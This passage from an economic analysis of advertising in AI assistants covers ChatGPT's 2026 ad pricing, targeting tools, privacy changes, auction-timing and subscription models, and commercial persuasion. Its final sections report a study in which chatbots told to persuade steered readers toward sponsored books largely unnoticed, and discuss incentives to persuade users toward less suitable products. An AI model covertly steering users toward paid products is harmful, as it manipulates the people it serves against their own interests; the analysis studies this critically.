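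The two ways of charging seem to bring in similar amounts. The Keyword reports a click-through rate of 0.91%, or about nine clicks per thousand views. At OpenAI's suggested maximum bids of $3 to $5 a click, a thousand views would bring in at most $27 to $46.

Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for conversions, such as purchases or other actions on their websites. When they choose click billing for these campaigns, OpenAI charges them for clicks rather than conversions, as many large platforms do. By the end of August, pay-per-click and outcome-optimized campaigns together made up the majority, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

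ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue was $1 billion, according to the same announcement, up from $100 million in March. An annualized figure projects the current pace over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned that much. The projection works out to about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, although some had ad-free plans or lived in countries without ads.

OpenAI's goals are much higher, at $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If revenue through August never ran above that month's pace, OpenAI would need to average a pace of at least $5.8 billion a year from September to December to reach the 2026 goal. It therefore has a strong reason to raise its ad income whether or not it ever earns a commission.

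By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. This is a running total, so fewer are active at any one time. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 20,000 advertisers for late August. OpenAI counts 89 countries with ads, and The Information counts 83. OpenAI's count fits better with Rijo (2026), *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries*, which gave 63 in September, before the 26 additions.

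OpenAI doesn't sell all of its ad space. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two companies whose software advertisers use to buy ads. The unsold space suggests that in some conversations no eligible advertiser bids enough, so having many advertisers overall does not guarantee two serious bidders for each ad.

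### How the system picks an ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are chosen for ChatGPT. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, to find possible ads. A language model interprets the chat and suggests candidates. Filters then check relevance, likely engagement, policy rules and advertisers' budgets. An auction decides the placement and price, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

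Advertisers can give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product may be relevant, but OpenAI does not guarantee that the ad will appear in them. Advertisers don't bid on keywords. A shoe seller paying by the click sets one maximum bid for a group of ads, and OpenAI's system works out which users seem to be trail runners.

This knowledge can still affect the price, because OpenAI weights bids by relevance. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but suppose it resembles Google's. If someone mentions muddy paths and the trail shoe scores twice as high as the road shoe, the trail seller wins and pays half the road seller's bid. More accurate scoring would widen the gap between the two scores and lower the price further.

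### The promise about answers

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that the code and models that select ads are separate from those that write the answers, and that by default ChatGPT doesn't have access to the ads below its responses. A user can share an ad with ChatGPT to ask about it.

ChatGPT's answers can influence which ads appear, even though ads are kept from influencing the answers. OpenAI lists the current chat, "including personalized model responses", among the information it uses to choose personalized ads. If ChatGPT recommends cushioned shoes because it remembers a user's knee injury, that recommendation can help determine which ad the user sees. Ad targeting can therefore benefit from what ChatGPT remembers about users.

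Outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had broken the promise. Qiu and Mei cite studies in which people often failed to notice ads woven into a chatbot's responses, and argue that changes in emphasis or framing are even harder to detect.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduces Sponsored Agents, AIs that openly represent a seller and that people can talk to after clicking an ad. OpenAI began testing them in September 2026. To build one, ChatGPT first crawls the company's website to produce a profile, according to MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*. The advertiser can then add its own instructions, product listings and forms for collecting customers' details.

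*챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing sponsored agents with some US advertisers. OpenAI labels chats with these agents as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and from the user's earlier conversations. If that separation holds, a shoe seller's agent receives only what the shopper tells it, though the system that brought the shopper there may have used much more information.

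### How the targeting grew

At launch in February, OpenAI could already draw on the current chat, past chats and the ads a person had hidden or clicked. It could also use memory, the information ChatGPT saves about someone between conversations. Around May, advertisers themselves could select a country and write context hints, but The Keyword reports that they could not target people by demographics, interests or behaviour.

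On April 30, OpenAI changed its US privacy policy to state that it also receives purchase data from advertisers and their partners, according to PPC Land. In early May it announced two tools for collecting such data. One is a pixel, code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do after clicking an ad. The other, the Conversions API, sends similar reports directly from the advertiser's servers.

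OpenAI said these reports would help it match ads to users and measure results. A marketplace's own checkout shows it which shoppers bought which products. The pixel gives OpenAI some of the same information without a checkout or a commission, which removes one advantage an integrated platform might otherwise have over an ad-only firm.

The new privacy policy also lets OpenAI give marketing partners cookie or device identifiers for users who haven't opted out, to help target ads on other platforms, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*. OpenAI says it does not share their conversations. eMarketer sees the change as a departure from OpenAI's promise never to sell user data to advertisers, although the policy doesn't authorize sales and OpenAI still makes that promise. Because OpenAI can share identifiers without selling them, the promise protects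 less than many users might assume.

In mid-May, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukenas published screenshots of an OpenAI tool for uploading customer lists. Advertisers can upload email addresses or phone numbers and show ads only to those people or to everyone else. PPC Land calculates that one file could hold about 7.8 million encoded addresses. Digital Applied (2026) dates OpenAI's terms for the tool to around June 17. By August 18, customer lists, geographic targeting and conversion optimization were available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). In October, OpenAI announced more measurement tools and partnerships in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

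Customer lists give bidders more information about users. A shoe seller still can't read anyone's chats, but it can create a campaign for past customers and bid more for them than for strangers. Conversion optimization probably has a similar effect, because the system can favour users it predicts will buy. Both features bring ChatGPT closer to the full disclosure in Zhang and colleagues' model.

They are also in tension with OpenAI's promise, in its launch announcement, of "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting." A list can contain millions of people, so using one doesn't necessarily break the promise. But advertisers can now choose their audience much more precisely than when they had only countries and topics.

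### Past chats, opt-outs and Europe

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI uses past chats to choose ads. In *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, Pogorelec (2026) wrote on August 31 that OpenAI did not yet do so and that users would have to opt in first. But OpenAI's launch announcement of February 9 lists past chats among the things it matches ads to. In late October, its help page for users still listed past chats and memory as used to choose ads if personalization is on, and dated their use to February 2026.

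The explanation is almost certainly geographical. OpenAI adds on the same help page that personalized ads are not initially available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Pogorelec's article doesn't mention Europe, but it appeared within days of the European launch and matches these rules. On the day it appeared, OpenAI said that its use of information from beyond the current conversation depended on the country and the user's settings.

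In the US, OpenAI uses past chats for ads if personalization is on. In the EEA and Switzerland, it starts with the current chat and basic information such as location. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference on its help page. A likely reason is European data protection law, which gives people the right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing.

Where personalization exists, users can turn it off, or turn off only the use of past chats and memory. They then see ads based mainly on the current chat. They can also delete their ad data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. Temporary chats have no ads. OpenAI says it does not accept political ads, place ads near discussions of personal health, mental health or politics, or show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

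Turning off personalization doesn't remove ads. To avoid ads, users can pay for a Plus or Pro subscription, or choose a free version with fewer messages and without tools such as image generation. This ad-free version limits how intrusive OpenAI can make its ads, because anyone who finds them too unpleasant can switch to it. But heavy users give up more by switching, and they are probably the users OpenAI has the most information about.

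### What the companies charge on sales

OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with Etsy, Shopify and Walmart among the participants, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. OpenAI then pulled back from checkout and its reported 4% fee. *How ChatGPT Ads Work*, by the marketing agency Top Growth Marketing, later described the feature as shut down and said OpenAI was relying on ads instead of a share of sales. The agency's account did not come from OpenAI, but it fits the earlier reports. ChatGPT Wallet has since restored a way to pay, initially without a fee.

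Google and Microsoft also introduced ways to buy through their assistants in January 2026, according to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026). Qiu and Mei's comparison covers these features and Perplexity's checkout, but not what the companies charge for them. Amazon charges its standard fees on sales in its store, so it should earn the usual 15% on a pair of running shoes that a shopper finds through its assistant.

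The table's entries for Google, Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity and Anthropic are as of May 2026. A dash means that neither Qiu and Mei nor the other sources discussed here give the information.

| Company and product | Ads in the assistant | Fee on sales | Data used to choose ads | Ad-free options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Below answers | None on Wallet purchases to start; 4% reported for the earlier Shopify checkout | Current chat, customer lists and purchase reports; also past chats and memory where personalization is on | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu; limited free version |
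| Google, AI Overviews | Above, below or inside summaries | — | Google's existing ad signals | None by default |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Below answers | — | The whole conversation in the current session | — |
| Amazon, shopping assistant | — | 15% on footwear sold in its store | — | — |
| Meta, Meta AI | None disclosed | — | Chats may influence ads on Meta's other services | No ads disclosed in chats |
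| Perplexity | None | — | Not applicable | All plans |
| Anthropic, Claude | None | — | Not applicable | All plans |

Google and Microsoft could be closer to an integrated platform than OpenAI is, because both combine ads with a way for users to buy products. Whether they are depends on their fees.

When a ChatGPT user clicks an Amazon ad and buys shoes, OpenAI earns the advertising fee and Amazon earns the commission. This separation of advertising and commission income resembles the one regulators want for marketplaces, except that the companies arrived at it by contract. Amazon can bid more for a user who is likely to buy, because it expects a commission on the sale. OpenAI may gain indirectly from matching ads to users better, but only if another advertiser bids high enough to make Amazon pay for the better match.

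### Real fees and the model's thresholds

The table compares these fees with the threshold commission rates in Zhang and colleagues' model, before and after the correction to the bids. Above the threshold, an integrated platform prefers more precision than an ad-only firm does.

| | Share of the sale price |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet, to start | 0% |
| Earlier ChatGPT checkout for Shopify merchants | 4% |
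| Korean site for handmade goods, without its advertising fee | 13% |
| Amazon, footwear | 15% |
| Threshold when few shoppers click on ads | 16% as published, 39% corrected |
| Threshold when most shoppers click on ads | 21% as published, 28% corrected |

Every fee is below every threshold. Amazon's fee comes close to the lowest threshold, but only before the correction. At these rates, the model predicts that a standalone ad network and an assistant with a sales fee would both choose zero precision. OpenAI would have to charge four times its old fee to reach even the lowest threshold.

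It is plausible that the two firms would behave alike, as predicted, but the prediction that neither would target its ads is wrong. OpenAI and Meta both target theirs, and ad revenue alone gives them a reason to, as long as enough advertisers compete.

A low commission could still add to that incentive. Suppose three sellers of trail shoes and three of road shoes compete for two ad places, and an assistant charges a 4% commission on each $120 pair. If the assistant knows nothing about the shoppers, a click is worth $3.99 on average to a seller. If it knows exactly which kind of shoe each shopper wants, sellers of that kind pay $5.32 a click. With 170 clicks per thousand shoppers, ad revenue rises by about $226. Better targeting also produces 4.25 more sales, which add about $20 in commission.

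In this example, with a 4% commission, an ad-only firm would pay up to $226 for perfect precision and the assistant would pay up to $246, or 9% more. At a 15% commission, perfect precision would raise ad revenue by $170 and commission by $76.50, so the assistant would pay 45% more than the ad-only firm. At ChatGPT's current commission of zero, the two would pay the same. A commission below the model's thresholds therefore still increases what the assistant would pay for precision, but at 4% the increase is small compared with the gain from advertising.

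OpenAI's former 4% fee would exceed the threshold of about 1% that applies when the platform's knowledge of users doesn't affect bids or prices. But OpenAI's ad auction probably wouldn't meet that condition, because relevance scores, customer lists and conversion optimization can all let what the platform knows about a user affect the price.

### Whether the growth in targeting supports the argument

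In about six months, OpenAI went from letting advertisers choose a country and describe a topic to offering targeting by customer list and campaigns optimized for purchases. Advertisers already expected these tools from its competitors. Meta had offered customer lists years earlier, and in May 2026 it extended the period for which advertisers can target their past customers from 180 to 730 days, PPC Land reports. OpenAI's expansion therefore does not show that assistants have an unusually strong incentive to target, since other ad-funded companies do the same.

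The timing also counts against commission as the main reason for OpenAI's targeting. OpenAI was retreating from checkout by March, but it then introduced purchase tracking, customer lists and conversion optimization while earning little or no commission on sales. If commission had been the main reason, OpenAI should have put less effort into targeting after the retreat. It may have expected to earn commissions later, so the timing doesn't rule out that motive.

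The early fall in ChatGPT's ad prices, from $60 to as little as $25 per thousand views, is also poor evidence that targeting makes ads cheaper, because it happened before OpenAI introduced customer lists. PPC Land links the decline to lower spending requirements and a wider range of advertisers. More bidders would normally raise an auction price, so the $60 was probably an introductory rate that smaller advertisers would not pay.

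A longer list of data sources does not prove that targeting has become more precise. OpenAI has reported improvements in the relevance of its ads, but none of these companies has published how often its guesses about users are correct. Click-through rate is a poor substitute for that figure because it also depends on where the ad appears and what it offers.

Europe might provide a better test of how targeting precision affects ad revenue. OpenAI sells ads in the EEA and Switzerland without personalization, so it could compare the prices of those ads with prices for similar ads elsewhere. Differences in advertisers and spending would complicate the comparison. Rijo also noted in September that there was almost no public data on how ChatGPT ads performed outside the US and UK. A randomized trial within one country, with past chats switched off for some users, would be more reliable.

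Neither test would show whether earning a commission makes a company want more precise targeting. To test that, a company would have to change its commission while keeping its advertising business much the same. OpenAI could provide such a case if it started charging a commission on Wallet purchases, but it has changed its ad system so often in 2026 that the commission's effect would be hard to isolate.

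## How a conversation changes the trade-off

A chat assistant differs from the marketplace in Zhang and colleagues' model in four ways. It learns about the user as they talk, it may show only one ad, it needs to know about the user anyway to answer well, and it can lose the user or sell them a subscription.

### When to show the ad

*Ads in Conversations* (Banchio, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) examines when an assistant should show an ad, given that it learns more from each message. In the paper's example, someone looking for running shoes reveals that they want trail shoes, then that they overpronate (roll the foot inward), then that they are an intermediate runner. Each fact rules out some shoes, and therefore some advertisers.

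In their model, two advertisers bid for a click before the conversation starts. Each ad has the same independent chance of suiting the user, who clicks only on an ad that suits them. The platform announces whether it will use a first-price or a second-price auction, but it can run the auction whenever it likes. The longer it waits, the better it knows which ads suit the user, so choosing when to run the auction amounts to choosing the targeting precision, β.

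Suppose both advertisers bid $4 per click and each ad suits half of all users. If the platform runs a second-price auction immediately, the winner pays $4 per click and gets a click half of the time, so the platform earns $2 on average. If the platform waits until it knows the user's taste, it earns $4 when both ads suit the user, which happens a quarter of the time, and nothing otherwise. Waiting therefore cuts its average income to $1, through the same thin-market effect that disclosure causes.

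The result holds for any two bids and any course the conversation might take. The proof has three steps:

1. In a second-price auction, the platform's expected income is the lower of the two scores, where a score is an advertiser's bid times the estimated chance of a click.
2. The platform can't expect its estimate to move in a particular direction. If the estimate is 50% now, the possible later estimates must average 50%, or the platform would already have changed it. Each score's average later value therefore equals its value today.
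3. The lower of two scores never exceeds either one. Its average later value can't exceed either score's value today, so it can't exceed the lower of today's scores.

Waiting never raises expected income, so the platform runs the auction immediately. An ad-funded assistant with two bidders would therefore choose to sell the ad before learning anything about the user, even though learning is free. The ad-only firm in the marketplace model makes the same choice.

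In a first-price auction, by contrast, the platform receives the higher of the two scores, which by the same reasoning can only rise on average with time. If the advertisers still bid $4, waiting would raise the platform's income from $2 to $3. But they expect the platform to wait, and each knows that its rival may drop out, so they bid much less.

Suppose advertisers' values for a click are spread evenly between $0 and $4. An advertiser who values a click at $4 would bid $2 in an ordinary first-price auction, but only $1 in this one. The platform earns $0.33 per conversation, compared with $0.67 from an immediate second-price auction. In general, the second-price auction earns 1/p times as much, where p is the chance that an ad suits a user, so it would earn ten times as much if each ad suited one user in ten.

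A minimum price changes the ranking. With the best minimum, $2 in this example, advertisers in a first-price auction can no longer bid so low. The platform still waits, and it now earns $0.92, the most any auction could earn here.

In a second-price auction with a minimum price, a platform that waits collects the lower bid if both ads suit and the minimum if only one does. Waiting earns more than selling at once only when the lower bid is less than twice the minimum. If some advertisers value a click at more than twice the minimum, the platform has an incentive to sell early, and those advertisers have reason to bid less so that it waits and their rival may drop out. The second-price auction then earns less than the first-price one. Banchio and colleagues' theorem shows only that the second-price auction can earn less, although their introduction says it always does. In the $4 example, no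 bid exceeds twice the minimum, so the platform waits and earns the same under both formats.

With three advertisers, even a second-price platform may want to learn about the ads before selling. In the version of the model where bad news about an ad arrives at random, the platform waits if the second-highest bid is less than twice the third. With bids of $4, $3 and $2, it lets the conversation run until it has ruled out one ad, then holds the auction between the remaining two advertisers. With bids of $4, $3 and $1, it sells at once, because the third bid is too low to make up for losing one of the others.

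A second-price platform with two bidders never waits to show an ad, so the chance that the user will leave doesn't affect it. A first-price platform has to weigh that risk. If the conversation reveals that an ad is unsuitable ten times as fast as users leave, and the bids are equal, the platform shows either ad once it is 90% sure that the ad is suitable. If one bid is twice the other, 80% is enough.

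*Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes a more general stopping rule by Saeed Alaei, Ali Makhdoumi and Azarakhsh Malekian. In each round of the conversation, the platform calculates a target score and shows the best available ad if it is worth at least that much. Otherwise, it keeps learning about the user. Suppose an ad is worth 20 cents now and would be worth 30 cents after one more answer. If 20% of users leave before then, waiting is worth 24 cents on average, so the platform waits. If 40% leave, waiting is worth only 18 cents, so it shows the ad now.

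In the Duke work, waiting is most valuable when the advertisers' products differ greatly, because a poor match is then more likely. In a second-price auction with two bidders, such differences are a reason not to wait, since learning the user's taste would leave only one serious bidder. The results probably differ because the Duke design covers payments as well as timing, so the platform can charge for a better match instead of relying on the runner-up's bid.

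Banchio and colleagues leave commission to future work, but the shoe prices used earlier give a rough idea of its effect. Suppose one in ten people who click on a suitable shoe buys it for $120, and the platform charges 15%. A click is then worth $4 to the seller after commission, and earns the platform $1.80 in commission. If the platform sells the ad at once, it earns $2 from the ad and $0.90 in commission. If it waits, it earns $1 from the ad and $1.35 in commission. Commission makes waiting less costly, but the platform's total still falls from $2.90 to $2.35. Waiting would pay only if the commission were above about 24%.

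All of these models allow only one ad per conversation. An assistant that shows ads below its answers can show one early and still show another three questions later. But by the later ad it has more information about the user and can no longer preserve competition among advertisers by selling early. If it remembers past chats, it may already have much of that information before the user's first message.

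Such an assistant would have to withhold some of its knowledge from the auction instead. If it used the Information-Bundling Position Auction described earlier, it would have no reason to rush, because learning more never lowers that auction's revenue.

### One sponsored place instead of two

The two-seller model does not cover a chat with a single ad. Zhang and colleagues require v, the value of a perfect match, to lie between t[α/((2 − α)δ) + ½] and 2t. That range is empty unless

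δ > 2α / (3(2 − α)).

If 70% of people click the top ad (α = 0.7), more than 36% must click the lower one. With a single ad, δ is zero.

The lower limit on v exists because precision raises prices, and raises them more when the lower ad gets fewer clicks. If that ad gets too few clicks, each seller raises its price until someone in the middle of the line would refuse to buy either product, and the formulas no longer apply.

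In Saremi and Subramanian's single-slot model, with v = 1 and t = 0.6 as in the first numerical example, full precision raises the price from 0.50 to 0.70, where a person in the middle is just willing to buy. For each person who looks at the ad, sales value rises from 0.42 to 0.70, while ad revenue falls from 0.42(1 − r) to zero, where r is the platform's commission rate. An integrated platform gains overall only if r is above about 60%. With two ads, the threshold for full precision was about 32% after the correction to the bids.

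The threshold is higher because much more ad revenue is at stake. With only one sponsored place, the loser sells nothing, so each seller bids its whole expected profit instead of just the value of the extra clicks at the top. This makes the original argument harder to apply to an assistant, at least when only two sellers compete.

The assistant's answer can also change how much an ad is worth to each seller. In the two-seller model, shoppers discover products only by clicking on ads, but an assistant may already have recommended the trail shoe for free. The trail seller then gains little from an ad below the answer, while the road seller might pay well for a chance to change the shopper's mind. As the assistant's answers improve, its ads may therefore become less valuable to the sellers whose products suit the user best.

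### Precision that comes with the service

An ad network learns about people mainly to sell ads. An assistant needs to know about its users even if it shows no ads, because it can't recommend running shoes sensibly without knowing where the person runs, what they can spend and whether they have a bad knee. Part of its targeting precision therefore comes from information it would gather anyway to help the user.

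Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, build this link into a model of an assistant with a monopoly. Write q for the quality of the service, and a for the amount of advertising, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. The assistant's ad income from a user is

λqa + k(a − a²/2).

The second term is income that doesn't depend on quality. In the first, λ measures how much more the ads are worth when the service is better, for instance because a more capable model predicts more accurately what the user wants. As evidence, Ji and colleagues cite Google, which uses its AI-written summaries to choose ads, and Microsoft, which says whole conversations make its ads more relevant. They acknowledge that neither example proves that better service raises ad income.

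Judging by the model, some of this by-product has a computing cost. With λ = 0.2 and a service that loses 60% of its usefulness at the maximum ad load, the platform provides useful service to the three-quarters of users who value it most. Without ads, it would serve only the top half. The extra quarter would get nothing useful if λ were zero. They get useful answers because good answers make their ads more valuable, so the computing power spent on these users is partly an investment in advertising.

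An assistant would build the rest of the user model even without ads, which affects how much it spends on targeting. In the earlier example with three sellers of each kind of shoe and no commission, each tenth of precision, measured by β, adds about $25 in ad revenue per thousand shoppers. Suppose the first tenth costs $4, the second $8, the third $12 and so on.

| | Precision needed for the service | Final precision | Spending made only for ads |
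|---|---|---|---|
| Ad network | 0 | 0.6 | $84 |
| Assistant that needs some knowledge of users | 0.5 | 0.6 | $24 |
| Assistant that needs detailed knowledge of users | 0.8 | 0.8 | $0 |

The last assistant targets its ads most accurately without spending anything extra. An assistant can therefore target ads better than an ad network while having less reason to invest in targeting.

OpenAI uses memory for both ChatGPT's answers and its ads, but purchase tracking, customer lists and conversion optimization don't improve the answers. Only spending on tools that don't improve the answers is clear evidence of an incentive to invest in ad targeting.

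Information that helps an assistant answer questions does not always help it sell products. An assistant may have detailed information about a user's software project but none about whether they need new shoes. Predicting purchases from a chat takes further work, so even an assistant with a detailed model of its user may invest something in targeting ads.

In Ji and colleagues' model, cheaper computing leads the platform to improve its service and show some users fewer ads. Total ad revenue can still rise because the remaining ads are worth more. Targeting could therefore improve as a by-product of better AI models, without any increase in the advertising budget.

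But using the user model for ads can damage it. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 US users of AI assistants in which 27% said that ads would make them less willing to use personalization. A business user might leave out internal details for fear that they would be used for ads, and the assistant would then give worse advice. People often do less about privacy than they say they will, so the true effect may be smaller. An ad network has less to lose from distrust, because it doesn't need people to confide in it.

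### When an ad costs more than it earns

Users who dislike ads can leave, and some can pay to remove them. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the marketplace model) works out when an assistant should show an ad to someone who might later subscribe.

For each question, the assistant chooses between an answer with an ad and one without. An ad brings in money immediately if the user engages with the answer, but repeated ads make the user more likely to leave permanently. Ad-free answers bring in nothing at first, but they build up the user's good experience, and the user subscribes after enough of it. From then on, the assistant earns the subscription fee and shows that user no ads.

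The best policy is a cutoff rule under which the assistant shows an ad only if the expected income from it is at least as large as the expected loss of future income. Suppose an ad earns 3 cents if the user engages, and there is a 90% chance that they will, so its expected income is 2.7 cents. The user's expected future value to the company is $10, and showing the ad lowers the chance that they stay by 0.2 percentage points, for an expected loss of 2 cents. The assistant should therefore show the ad. It should not show the ad to a user who dislikes ads twice as much, because the expected loss is then 4 cents, or to one who is about to subscribe and is worth $50, because the expected loss is then 10 cents.

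In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, always showing ads brought in the most money early but lost users and subscribers. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers but had the highest initial cost. The cutoff rule earned the most overall by adjusting to each user. The simulation illustrates the assumptions but doesn't test them against real behaviour.

The case for ad-free answers depends heavily on one of those assumptions, that only ad-free answers count towards the experience that leads users to subscribe. But if OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, someone who sees an ad in ChatGPT still gets an equally good answer. If such answers also encouraged people to subscribe, the case for ad-free answers would be weaker.

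Zhang, Jiao and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether ads drive people to subscribe. In their main model, a user who has seen more ads doesn't need as much good experience before subscribing, presumably because they want to escape the ads. In an extension, seeing more ads makes users less likely to subscribe. This matters for targeting because, if people subscribe to get away from irrelevant ads, more relevant ads would reduce the number of subscribers.

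They also report that the company's total payoff can be higher when ads are less profitable, because showing fewer of them builds up subscriptions. But if ads became more profitable and nothing else changed, a company following the best policy could show the same ads as before and earn more from each, so its total payoff couldn't fall. The reported result must come from one of the cruder policies or from chance variation in the simulation.

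### What rivals change

A better rival makes users less likely to engage with any given answer. According to Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, this lowers the income from ads and makes it more important to keep users happy, so an ad must earn more to be worth showing. In the main model, subscribers never leave, so subscriptions protect the assistant from competition.

The reasoning is plausible, but the proof relies on an added condition about the long-run advantage of ad-free answers. The opposite could also happen. If a user will probably switch to a rival next month whatever the company does, their future use is worth little to the company, which then has more reason to show them ads before they leave.

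How rivals affect targeting depends on what bothers people about ads. If people dislike irrelevant ads, a company facing an ad-free rival such as Claude would want more precise targeting, since better ads drive away fewer users. If they dislike having their conversations used, the company would want less precision, or would at least use less of what it knows. The model can't settle this because it takes the income from each ad as given and leaves out the company's choice of precision.

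### Can subscriptions play the part of commission?

In the original argument, commission matters because it rises with targeting precision and a separate advertising firm would ignore it. Such a firm would also ignore subscription fees. If OpenAI split off its ad business, the new company would want to keep users who see ads, but it wouldn't care how many of them later subscribed. A company that earns both advertising and subscription income therefore values each loyal user more.

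The first condition is a problem for the comparison because a person who pays for an ad-free plan leaves the ad auction, whereas a commission and an advertising fee can come from the same sale. In Ji and colleagues' model, a platform sorts users into plans with different quality, prices and amounts of advertising. With λ = 0.2, k = 0.15 and a 60% loss of usefulness at the maximum ad load, about 15% of users choose an ad-free plan.

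Better targeting could enter this model in several ways, and each reduces the number of ad-free subscribers:

| Effect of better targeting | Share of users on ad-free plans |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Good service adds more to ad income (λ rises to 0.3) | 10% |
| Every ad earns more (k rises to 0.2) | 12% |
| Ads do less harm to the service (the loss falls to 50%) | 11% |

When ads become more valuable or less annoying, the platform moves some users from ad-free plans to plans with a few ads. Ad income rises, but fewer people pay to avoid ads. In the two-seller model, by contrast, commission rises with precision.

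Advertising can still let the platform charge its remaining ad-free subscribers more, because ads make the cheaper plans less useful and premium users are less tempted to switch. The equations imply that ads raise the price of ad-free service by k/4, as long as the least interested users get no useful service. In this example, ad-free subscribers pay about 5% to 8% more for the same service. The increase depends only on k, so precision that works by raising λ does not affect it.

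Retention is more like commission, because if relevant ads keep people using the assistant, greater precision brings in more ad views and more chances to sell a subscription. But retention depends on users being satisfied, whereas in the two-seller model commission rises mainly because sellers charge more. If shoppers blamed the assistant for the higher prices and left, greater precision would reduce its subscription income, even though it would raise a marketplace's commission. They might not blame the assistant, though, since few people know how ad targeting affects prices.

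Subscriptions could matter more than advertising in such decisions. At August's pace, ChatGPT's ads bring in about $1,000 a year per thousand weekly users. Suppose a subscriber brings in $100 of profit a year. If better targeting raised ad income by 10% but led one fewer person in a thousand to subscribe, the company would gain nothing. If the better ads instead led one more person in a thousand to stay and later subscribe, the company would gain twice the extra ad income.

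Subscriptions give a company a strong reason to make its assistant understand users, since people will pay for answers that fit them. This is a reason to invest in memory and model quality, even for a company that carries no ads. It isn't a reason to invest in purchase tracking or customer lists, which never benefit subscribers and which free users might resent.

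## When knowing the user also helps to persuade

Someone tells an assistant that they run on muddy paths, that their knee sometimes hurts and that they need new shoes. The assistant describes a $120 cushioned trail shoe, mentions the knee, and the person buys the shoe. This could be matching, if they would have picked the same shoe after reading a fair description of every shoe in the shop and the assistant only saved them the search. It could also be persuasion, if a plain $80 shoe would have suited them just as well and they would have bought it had the assistant not mentioned the knee.

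The sales record looks the same either way. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the person would have bought from an assistant that no advertiser was paying. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a person chooses a product when someone has altered the assistant's output for commercial reasons, minus the probability when nobody has. Nobody can observe that difference for a single purchase, but researchers can estimate it by randomly assigning people either a neutral assistant or one that promotes certain products.

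A sponsored position can produce such a difference just by getting a product noticed. Persuasion also changes which product people pick from those they have already seen. In the two-seller model, each shopper's taste is fixed, so more precise targeting only helps match shoppers with the shoes they already prefer. A seller that learns a shopper prefers the rival's shoe cuts its bid because it can't change the shopper's mind. If an assistant's words could, the seller might keep bidding.

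### How much persuasion would cancel the loss

In the first numerical example from Zhang and colleagues' model, full precision cuts ad revenue by 37%, from 0.0145(1 − r) to 0.0091(1 − r) per shopper. Suppose the ad firm also controls the wording of the sponsored placement, and knowing the shopper lets it write text that sells better. If the better text raises the placement's value by the same percentage for either seller, both sellers raise their bids by that percentage, and the price rises with them.

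To bring revenue back up from 0.0091 to 0.0145, persuasion has to raise the placement's value by about 60% if product prices stay at the level the model predicts for full precision. If sellers had not raised their product prices when targeting improved, the loss would have been 29%, and an increase of 40% would have been enough.

The figure is so high because a percentage increase leaves a bid of zero at zero. With full precision, the losing seller bids nothing for the 54% of shoppers who would never buy its shoe, so the whole increase has to come from the other 46%. Persuasion raises ad revenue much more if it can sell a road shoe to a trail runner. If knowing the shoppers let a seller in the top place persuade about one in 40 of the people who would otherwise never buy from it, the losing bids would rise enough to cancel the loss.

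This gives the ad firm a bad incentive. Suppose a seller of trail shoes and a seller of road shoes compete in a second-price auction to advertise to a trail runner. Better arguments for the trail shoe raise only the winning bid, and the ad firm earns nothing extra because the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The firm earns more if it can also persuade the runner to buy the road shoe, which suits the runner less, because that raises the runner-up's bid. The problem is smaller with several sellers of trail shoes, because the runner-up then also sells a suitable shoe.

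Only persuasion that depends on knowing the user counts towards the 60%. If the firm's text works equally well on strangers, sellers will pay for it no matter how precisely the firm targets its ads. The text then raises ad revenue without giving the firm a reason to learn more about its users.

If knowing the user made persuasion sufficiently more effective, an ad-only firm that controlled the wording would also want precision, even with only two bidders and no commission. An integrated platform would have a stronger reason to want it only if persuasion also increased the value of sales. A marketplace earns the same $18 commission when a shopper is persuaded to buy one $120 shoe instead of another. It earns more when persuasion leads to a purchase that would not otherwise have happened, or moves someone to a more expensive product.

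### Chatbots with something to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A random fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The last column of the table shows how accurately participants could name the promoted books afterwards, counting those who noticed no bias as zero.

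| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
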